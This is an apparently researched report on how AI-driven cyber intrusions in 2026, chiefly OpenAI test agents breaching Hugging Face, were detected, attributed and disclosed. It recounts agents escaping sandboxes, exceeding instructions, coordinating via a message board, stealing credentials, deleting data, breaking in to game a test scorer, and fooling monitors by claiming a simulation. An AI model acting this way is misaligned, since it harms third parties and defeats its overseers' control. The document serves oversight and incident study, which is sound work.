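# Reporting and Verifying AI-Driven Cyber Incidents When Companies Disclose Little

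## What these incidents are and who holds the evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents when they got onto the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not find the link to its test until 20 July.

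In *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*, Constantin (2026) counted at least four such disclosures within a month by 5 August, involving models from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In many respects these are ordinary computer intrusions, with exposed passwords, unpatched software and copied data. The evidence is unusual because an AI agent usually leaves a written record of every step and often of its reasons, while a human intruder rarely keeps notes. But whoever ran the agent holds that record and may prefer not to show it.

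### The terms

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands or opening web pages, over many steps. The model only produces text, and ordinary software carries out the actions. A tool call is a single action the agent requests, together with its result. For example, the model writes a command to list the files in a folder, and the software runs it and returns the list as text for the model to use in its next step.

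Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them apart from other systems. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because agents need software to work with. OpenAI's sandbox let agents fetch software packages from an internal store, and the agents used that store to get out.

A transcript is the record of one agent run. It includes the agent's tool calls and, if the operator keeps it, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. The best public description of such records is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 transcripts on OpenAI's premises. Many were millions of tokens (word fragments)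 long. The transcripts included approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions.

An agent's chain of thought is the closest thing to direct evidence of why it did something, but it may be getting less useful. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI tested Astra, a newer model, and found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about misbehaviour.

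Two more terms come from conventional security work. An indicator of compromise is a trace, such as a network address, an account or a file fingerprint, that others can use to recognise the same intrusion. Attribution is the finding that a particular model, operator or organisation was behind an activity. For human attackers, this usually means naming a criminal group or a state. Attributing an agent's activity involves establishing more, because thousands of customers may run the same model and one operator may run several models at once.

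### Four kinds of incident

In most of the cases that made news in the summer of 2026, an agent being tested reached systems outside its test. The word "escape" describes these cases only loosely. OpenAI's agents broke out through a previously unknown flaw. The Claude models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) used an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately turned on internet access, and its *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that no agent left its sandbox.

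Whoever ran the test is the most likely to disclose this kind of incident, because the victim may not have noticed anything. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had detected the activity. Hugging Face, however, detected its intruder before OpenAI did. Independent researchers also traced OpenAI's agents through a German programming wiki's public edits after the agents took over the wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed that case only after Reuters had reported it.

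A deployed agent can also exceed its user's instructions outside any test and without an attacker. METR calls this overreach and measures it by how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. Examples in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include circumventing safeguards and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have. The victim is often the user or the company that deployed the agent, so the whole incident can take place inside one firm. Some cases appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model, and companies reported others to METR privately. Outsiders probably undercount this kind of incident more than the other three.

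In other incidents, a human attacker directs an agent. Before the Hugging Face case, attackers had used AI to generate code, write phishing emails or automate individual tasks, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The attacker has strong reasons to keep quiet, so disclosure is left to the victim, or to the developer if the attacker used the model through the developer's own service and the developer noticed the misuse. If the attacker runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on private machines, no company has a transcript.

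To the victim, this can look exactly like a test gone wrong. On 16 July Hugging Face was still considering whether somebody had used a hosted model after bypassing its safety rules, or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both explanations implied an attacker with a purpose, which was wrong in each case.

Finally, an outsider can hijack a company's own AI tool, typically by prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the tool will read and the tool follows them as if they came from its user. The company that runs the tool is then both operator and victim. It is the natural party to disclose the incident, since it may hold both the tool's transcripts and the evidence of damage, but disclosure means admitting that its own tool carried out the attack. The four kinds can also overlap. One agent under test at AISI attempted a hijack itself when it tried to leave malicious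 instructions for other AI systems to read and obey.

### Who holds which records

Six sorts of party can hold a piece of the evidence.

| Party | Records it holds | What it cannot see | Likely reasons for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trained the model | Transcripts, chains of thought, the model's identity and settings, logs of its own network | Most of what happened on the victim's side, including whose data the agent took | Legal and reputational risk; trade secrets in the transcripts |
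| Testing contractor, which runs tests for developers | Task instructions, sandbox settings, network logs, often transcripts | How the developer trained the model; damage beyond the test | Duties to the developers that pay it; its own mistakes |
| Platform, a hosting, cloud or software service the agent used | Accounts, uploads, addresses and times of access | Who or what is behind an account, and for what purpose | Customers' privacy; abuse that looks routine |
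| Victim | Network traffic, logs of its own machines, the list of exposed data and passwords | Which model it was, its instructions and its reasoning | Ignorance of the intrusion; fear of losing customers |
| Maker of the flawed software | Reports of the flaw, the code, the fix | Attacks on copies that customers run themselves | Details could help other attackers before customers update |
| Authorities | Reports that companies file, and whatever the law lets them demand | Anything that nobody reported | Confidential filings; open inquiries |

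A contractor that tests models for several developers can notice a pattern across competitors that no single developer could find in its own transcripts. Irregular, a security firm, ran tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a post on outside testing, OpenAI (2026) reported learning from Irregular on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website. OpenAI also reported that Irregular had mentioned related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment.

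Platforms see a great deal of activity but have little context for it. PyPI, the public registry of software for the Python programming language, automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it. The registry handled the package as ordinary malware, and Anthropic supplied the context later. In another incident, a customer of the cloud company Modal had left an access point open to anyone, and OpenAI's agents ran code through it. Modal's technology chief said that the agents had not compromised the platform, according to the software developer Willison's weblog (2026). A platform's computers can relay an attack without the platform being compromised, so its statement that it is secure does not settle whether it holds relevant records.

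The maker of the flawed software may have the least evidence. OpenAI's agents exploited a package store called Artifactory, which JFrog makes, but OpenAI ran its own copy. As Willison pointed out, JFrog's notes for a later version credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. The notes are good independent evidence that the flaws were real, but not of how anyone used them.

Outsiders often cannot tell whom to ask for evidence. Anthropic has not named its three victims, and OpenAI's technical report identifies one platform, where its agents stored stolen credentials, only as "Organization 1". Authorities can also withhold details. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, Nolan reported, although the date determines whether OpenAI met the legal deadline.

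### Why no party sees the whole chain

Hugging Face was unusually well informed for a victim. Its staff recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, according to the passage skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The logs revealed far more than network traffic would have, but the staff still had to infer the motive. They concluded that the agent had come to steal the solutions to its test, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

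Wijk and colleagues, who could read the chains of thought, reached a somewhat different answer. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face was right that the agents were cheating, but the difference matters for prevention, because moving the answer keys somewhere safer would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

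The developer has the opposite problem. On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the break-in had affected its data, while the transcripts of the agents responsible were on OpenAI's own servers. Once a developer knows where to look, it can find part of the damage in its transcripts, because they include the result of every tool call. OpenAI was eventually able to report that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. But transcripts cannot show whose information was in those repositories, or whether anyone else picked up the credentials that the agents left in public places. Somebody has to examine the victim's systems and talk to its customers to find that out.

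The outside investigators studied the agents' reasoning in detail but did not assess the extent of the security compromise, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it.

### Five questions for any account

Because the evidence is scattered, an account can be well supported on one point and little better than a guess on another. It helps to consider five questions separately: did the incident happen, was an AI model involved, which model was it, how much did the model decide without a human, and what harm followed?

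Logs from the victim or a platform are the best evidence of whether anything happened on real systems. A transcript alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent may be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the package to PyPI, first noted that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, and someone who read only its chain of thought might well have agreed.

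From outside, the evidence that an AI model was involved is mostly circumstantial. Hugging Face pointed to many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which suggests an AI model, but conventional automated tools also work fast and in bulk. On the German wiki, roughly half of the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. This was a strong lead, but it proved little because anyone can choose such a name.

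Whoever launched a model can easily identify it, but doing so is very hard for everyone else. AISI ran seven models and could attribute all 19 unsanctioned actions it found, 17 to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face had thousands of logged events but could not name the model. Wijk and colleagues attributed about 95% of the agents in that attack to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not exclude a small contribution from other models. The split matters to the public because GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale, although the tested copies ran with some safeguards off.

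The word "autonomous" needs the most care. Hugging Face used it on 16 July, when nobody there knew who had started the agents or with what instructions. Its logs supported only the claim that no human seemed to be directing each step. To judge how much a model decided for itself, an investigator needs the instructions as well as the steps. Anthropic had told its models to break into a target and had wrongly told them they had no internet access, so humans ordered an attack and a human mistake supplied real targets. OpenAI's agents made much more of the decision themselves. OpenAI had told them to use one specified vulnerability and nothing else, but they went to Hugging Face anyway, some of them on assignments from other agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called for mandatory disclosure of both the instructions and the steps after cyber incidents, according to SoftwareReviews'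 *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

Harm usually takes longest to establish, and early accounts of it change. Hugging Face first reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still checking for effects on customers and partners. Its 27 July reconstruction added findings about customer content, and later edits corrected the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets, as Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records.

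The seriousness of an agent's conduct is also a poor guide to the damage it causes. The agent in AISI's test invented people and used them to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Claude Opus 4.7 used only basic techniques against a company whose name happened to match a fictional target's, but got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

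## How the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI's agents

On 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had been investigating the break-in for about a week, and OpenAI had been investigating its own agents for a day. OpenAI staff had already seen agents misuse an internal service in May and June, and they restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

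### Warnings inside OpenAI

The service was Artifactory, the store from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents first left a file of their own there on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive links that it could not open because it had no internet access. It wrote a file to Artifactory during a failed attempt to get online through the store.

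Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file. It left a note in Artifactory in case another agent had a copy: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" More agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could take part without breaking in, and a security tool that looks for break-ins would have had little to detect.

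By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet, partly with the help of the notes. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, along with some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report describes no response to this.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the store. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines to see which services answer. The responders correctly traced the traffic to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

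OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe machines, so the staff may have thought the sweep was part of the test. But a message board linking separate test runs was not part of the test, and the responders knew about it.

The agents continued until their traffic caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July. On 5 July, another alert led responders to an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands, which meant someone had taken over the store as an administrator. OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, staff blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the public internet, and that afternoon they started a new message board in a different part of the rebuilt store.

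The repairs changed the software but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the later attack during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, so the model had a chance to learn to look for both.

OpenAI attributes part of the failure to poor communication. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had identified it again on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were still not aware of the board or of what it meant.

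OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, staff had an alert, understood most of what had caused it, and let the run continue.

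### What Hugging Face could see

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate possible attacks from everyday noise in its security data, and a combination of signals exposed the intruder. The company later announced improvements, including an alarm that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

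Much of the best evidence came from the logs of a code sandbox outside Hugging Face. The sandbox was a Modal customer's open application, which the agents used as their base for the whole campaign. In an extract that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face explains that its staff retrieved some of the logs while shutting the intruder out, then matched them to individual commands and to records from the company's own systems.

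Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

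Analysis agents built on GLM-5.2 put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, extracted indicators of compromise and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The model also helped decipher most of the payloads, which the intruder had split into chunks and encrypted. Language models can misread commands or report connections that don't exist, so the match with Hugging Face's own system logs is an important check on the result.

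None of this identified the attacker's model, because a command to list files looks the same whichever model wrote it. Hugging Face noticed that the intruder's software seemed to be built on a harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) for security research. This lead turned out to be close to the truth, but researchers, security firms and criminals could all have been running something similar.

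Hugging Face published its detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward. The accompanying animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives a total of 17,613 actions. A chart in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
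|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving into Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

The total includes 4,914 actions from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got into Hugging Face's production systems, so it is not a count of actions against Hugging Face. The company knows about those early steps largely because it recovered logs from the outside machine. The peak on 11 July fits OpenAI's records, in which an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 UTC that day. This agreement is reassuring, but the two chronologies are not fully independent because OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's timeline.

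Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The agent's commands support his claim about mapping better than his claim about motive.

### How the two sets of evidence met

When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the break-in with its own tests. (The notes on OpenAI's August conference talk by Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, list this contact under 16 July. The later technical report has the 17th.)

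OpenAI found the connection through a separate attack. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts belonging to Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and over the next few hours they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of its secure stores. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37 UTC. According to OpenAI, none of this contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended six days earlier. If the agents' activity on 19 July had been less noticeable, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out what they had done the week before.

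While investigating the alert, the responders found that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run had stored a file publicly on the platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to one user's account there, which agents had been using to store and stage files. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

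Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intruder. It said its investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI concluded that day that the two cases were probably connected and announced its involvement on 21 July.

Finding Hugging Face credentials in the account showed that whoever used the account had obtained them, but not that the same party had broken into Hugging Face. Some Hugging Face credentials had been available to anyone. The agents collected 14 of them from a public dataset, for example.

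The two replaced credentials are stronger evidence because Hugging Face had identified them as taken by its intruder, so the contents of the account matched part of a known theft. Replacement alone would have been weak evidence, since Hugging Face was also changing many of its secrets as a precaution. OpenAI writes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. That caution is justified because the agents had left stolen material in public places, where somebody else could have picked it up.

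The Organization 1 account appeared in two separate investigations, which makes coincidence unlikely, but the account did not show who had used it. It belonged to an outsider whose login had leaked, and the agents had found the login in a public archive of pasted text, where others could have found it too.

Only the hostname, which belonged to OpenAI's internal package server, pointed to OpenAI. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for that name to appear in an investigation of an attack on another company, but an outsider could have broken into the server and used it as a relay, or an attacker could have planted the name to mislead investigators. A hostname also cannot show whether a person or a model carried out the attack, or which model.

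OpenAI could settle these questions because it had the transcripts and server logs, which link individual test runs to individual commands. With this evidence, the attribution is very strong. OpenAI's records are consistent with Hugging Face's, and OpenAI accepted responsibility for something it had good reason to deny. Wijk and colleagues later read transcripts themselves and also attributed the attack to OpenAI's models.

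Neither company could have established all this alone. Hugging Face had a hostname and an account but could not see the tests, while OpenAI had a set of stolen credentials but did not know which ones Hugging Face's intruder had taken. Outsiders have even less evidence, because Hugging Face removed hostnames and other indicators from its published timeline and OpenAI has kept Organization 1 anonymous. Both companies had decent reasons to withhold these details, since the owner of a leaked account has done nothing wrong. But the omissions mean the public cannot repeat the match and has to trust people who saw the private evidence.

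Sharing indicators of compromise earlier might have saved a few days. Hugging Face's staff had extracted some by 16 July, but the announcement contained none. If it had included the Artifactory hostname, somebody at OpenAI might have recognised it at once. OpenAI's report does not make clear whether Hugging Face had noticed the hostname by then. Publishing it would also have been risky, because a machine in an attacker's logs may belong to another victim, such as the Modal customer whose application the agents used as their base. A private message to the hostname's owner would have avoided that problem.

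Unusually, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion to the public four days before OpenAI knew that its model was responsible. A system that relied on developers to announce such incidents would have produced no report until 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, its first warning would have come from OpenAI's discovery of the credentials.

### The confirmed scope

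The agents ran code on 41 production machines, all belonging to the service that processes datasets on Hugging Face. They gained full control of the underlying computer on at least one of these machines. They also obtained what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to a connected cluster, a group of machines that staff manage together. OpenAI's report also describes the initial access to that cluster as read-only, so "administrator-equivalent" may not mean that the agents could change everything in it. They created new workloads in two other clusters.

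The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, several cloud environments, its code repositories and its internal messaging service. They downloaded four private code repositories, altered a private repository and proposed a change to the code. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached Hugging Face's products. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its published software packages were clean.

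According to Hugging Face, the only customer content involved was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, another set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents also read operational records of search queries. Consistent with this, OpenAI's report describes agents downloading a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. Agents also encrypted a smaller private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset, where anyone could download them.

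Beyond Hugging Face, OpenAI counted four accounts that the agents accessed on four other services. The agents used one as a relay and staging area and one to store data, and only read from the other two. They also passed information through public tools such as text-sharing and screenshot websites, without breaking into them. OpenAI found no evidence of wider harm to Organization 1, but it does not report that Organization 1 confirmed this from its own logs. Modal, however, has made its own statement.

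OpenAI was also a victim. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) presented its findings as preliminary in a post on 21 July. It added to the post on 28 July and released the full technical report on 26 August.

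| Point | 21 July | 28 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "more capable pre-release model" | The unnamed model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release | The research model did most of it; separate actions by GPT-5.6 Sol; another internal model attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| Way onto the internet | An unknown flaw in an unnamed package store, then movement between machines until one had internet access | The store was Artifactory; OpenAI had reported further flaws in it | Agents went out through Artifactory itself; they had exploited other flaws in it since May |
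| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally | No change | The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack; Hugging Face's evidence helped establish the link on 20 July |
| Earlier warnings | None | None, apart from a few accounts that models accessed in other tests | Message board in May; alerts on 27 June and 5 July; restart on 7 July |
| Damage at Hugging Face | Test solutions taken from a production database | A "platform-level compromise" | 41 machines, four private repositories, credentials and limited internal data |
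| Other services | None, apart from the package store's maker | Four accounts on four services, plus public web tools | Details of the Organization 1 account and the application hosted on Modal |
| Shutdown of the research model | Not covered | Deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers | All training and use stopped on 25 July; staff found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July |

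Most of the changes are what one would expect from an investigation in progress, but the change in how OpenAI described the models is subtler. "Pre-release" suggested a product that customers would soon be using, and the July update corrected that. The update also said that no model planned for upcoming release had been "involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The August report does not contradict this, but it reveals that a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, had regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stresses that this model and Astra had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Still, anyone relying on the July statement would have thought that the problem involved fewer models than it did.

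News coverage narrowed the attribution further. OpenAI had named a combination of models, but Axios' headline was *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The sentence about discovery in the first post, published in July, is accurate but misleading. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the Hugging Face intrusion by itself. OpenAI's team did find anomalous activity internally, but the alert concerned a different attack, and Hugging Face had by then stopped the intrusion into its own systems and disclosed it publicly.

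The account of how the agents got out also changed. In July, OpenAI said they had moved through its research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. In the August version, they used Artifactory to make connections that the sandbox did not allow, and the wider attack on OpenAI's own machines was separate. Protecting a similar test would require different fixes depending on which account is correct.

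OpenAI was slowest to publish the history of missed warnings. Some of it came out on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison's notes on the talk include the message board, the June compromise and the July outage, but not the alert of 27 June or the decision to let the run continue. Both are in the August report. Lack of evidence cannot fully explain the delay, because responders had known about the alert for more than three weeks when OpenAI published its first post. The people who wrote the post may not have known about it, since the same information had been passed on poorly earlier in the month.

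According to Willison's account of the talk, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the July outage, but according to the report, staff preserved the storage of the compromised store. Both can be true if OpenAI deleted the messages only from the working system and kept a copy. Investigators would want to know whether a copy exists, since the early messages are the best record of how the agents learned to cooperate.

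In September, Reuters reported researchers' findings that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May (CNA, *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller traced two compromised accounts to 13 May and found that the agents had used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. The agents appeared to be looking for a way in, but there was no evidence that they had succeeded, and neither the researchers nor OpenAI saw this activity as part of the July intrusion.

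OpenAI responded that it had disclosed the 13 May incident in its August report and had told Hugging Face privately about the related activity. In the report's entry for that day, an agent uses one exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. The report does not mention a second account on that date or malformed files, so the public disclosure covered only part of what the researchers found.

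Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the much larger July incident if it had spotted this behaviour in May. Spotting it then would have given OpenAI more time, but might not have prevented the incident. OpenAI spotted similar behaviour on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and kept the test running.

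## How labs and testers found further incidents in their own records

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, other developers had reason to reread their test records. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and found signs of trouble the same day. Over the next two weeks, OpenAI, Meta and AISI disclosed further incidents, and a security firm reported one involving a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In most of these cases, the people running the tests hadn't noticed anything at the time.

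### How a search of old runs works

In a retrospective search, staff choose which past runs to examine and decide what counts as unauthorised contact with outside systems. They search the transcripts and network logs for such contact, read the hits by hand and notify whoever the agent reached. They can miss incidents at every step.

Anthropic chose to review 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Its staff stopped all cyber tests on the first day, had identified three incidents by the second, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent for this quick search, and that the agent had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering records for METR's inquiry, and found a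 fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Reading the July search results more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because the search had not covered those runs.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, though there may have been less severe ones.

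The definition of an incident can change the count a great deal, so Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's 19 actions are not comparable. Anthropic counted cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems without permission, while AISI counted every distinct action that went beyond the limits of its test. One AISI entry covers an agent that, among other things, registered accounts with outside network services, which might not have counted under Anthropic's definition.

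A language model searching transcripts can be misled by the agent's own reasoning, as Anthropic found when it ran one of its monitoring systems on the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the run where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The agent's chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When staff removed the chain of thought and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

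The chain of thought can also help searchers. In another of the incidents, the same monitor would probably have caught nothing if the model had not written in its chain of thought about the harm it was causing. A careful search would probably run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

Network logs don't depend on what the agent writes, but in a hacking test they are full of attacks that the agent is supposed to carry out. Irregular, the contractor behind the tests in which Anthropic found its incidents, has complained that existing monitoring tools flag most of this legitimate activity. Staff who see thousands of false alarms can easily overlook a real incident.

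Human reviewers can also accept an agent's account too readily. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It later withdrew this, conceding that Claude's statements alone did not justify such strong claims about its beliefs. Anthropic's researchers had shown the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the agent had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions.

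Notifying the victim is the last step. It also gives the developer a chance to check its findings, because the victim may have logs the developer has never seen. Delay makes this harder, since companies often keep logs for only a limited time.

### What Anthropic found

The three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July took place in six runs, and the earliest was in April. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company whose name matched a fictional target's. In the PyPI case, 15 outside systems installed the package. One was a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get into that company's database. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

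In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. In the overview of its later assessment, it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletion is a significant addition because a company can replace stolen credentials but may not be able to recover deleted records.

Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI run, but in July it said it could not yet release the others without exposing the organisations affected. Withholding them is reasonable, though it means outsiders can check the model's conduct in only one of the four cases.

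### Irregular and its clients

Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic blamed the open internet connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the machines were online.

Two days after Anthropic notified Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had done something similar. OpenAI disclosed the case on 4 August. Again, the name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real website through a basic weakness. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI did not name the model or the website, or say when the attack happened or how many runs Irregular had searched. The other incident in the post was AISI's, which OpenAI had learned about only the day before.

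Meta's case came out through the press on 5 August, when Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and other outlets. In a statement that Shepparton News carried from Reuters, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service.

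The quoted statement does not cover the alleged changes to the victim's systems, which would be the most serious part of the incident. It also omits the date, the victim's name and the number of runs. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the disclosure raised fundamental questions. Her concerns included how Meta detects unusual behaviour and who authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

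In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that a spokesperson for the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. The spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues", but would not explain whether the phrase referred to faulty settings or to undisclosed incidents.

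Irregular gave its fullest reply on 14 August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which concentrates on a test where a model plays a malicious employee trying to reach a company's database. Engineers had made up a company name, but their background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. The models stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain.

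According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, which made them hard to spot. The company also works to short deadlines, typically 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests. It said it had fixed the problem before the first public disclosure and had made sure the affected parties were notified. It held back its own account so that clients could disclose first, and it promised to share further findings where relevant.

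Critics were not satisfied with what Irregular had disclosed. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, pointed out that the company had still not said how many attacks there were in total. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that there was little detail about the repairs.

A contractor has good reasons to let its clients disclose incidents first, since the transcripts may contain the clients' secrets and the victims may need time to secure their systems. But two of Irregular's claims are hard to reconcile with what its clients have disclosed.

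Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. A duplicated company name can explain the attacks by Opus 4.7, but not the PyPI upload or the scan of 9,000 targets. These tests may all have shared the same open connection, in which case the fault affected more tests than Irregular's wording suggests.

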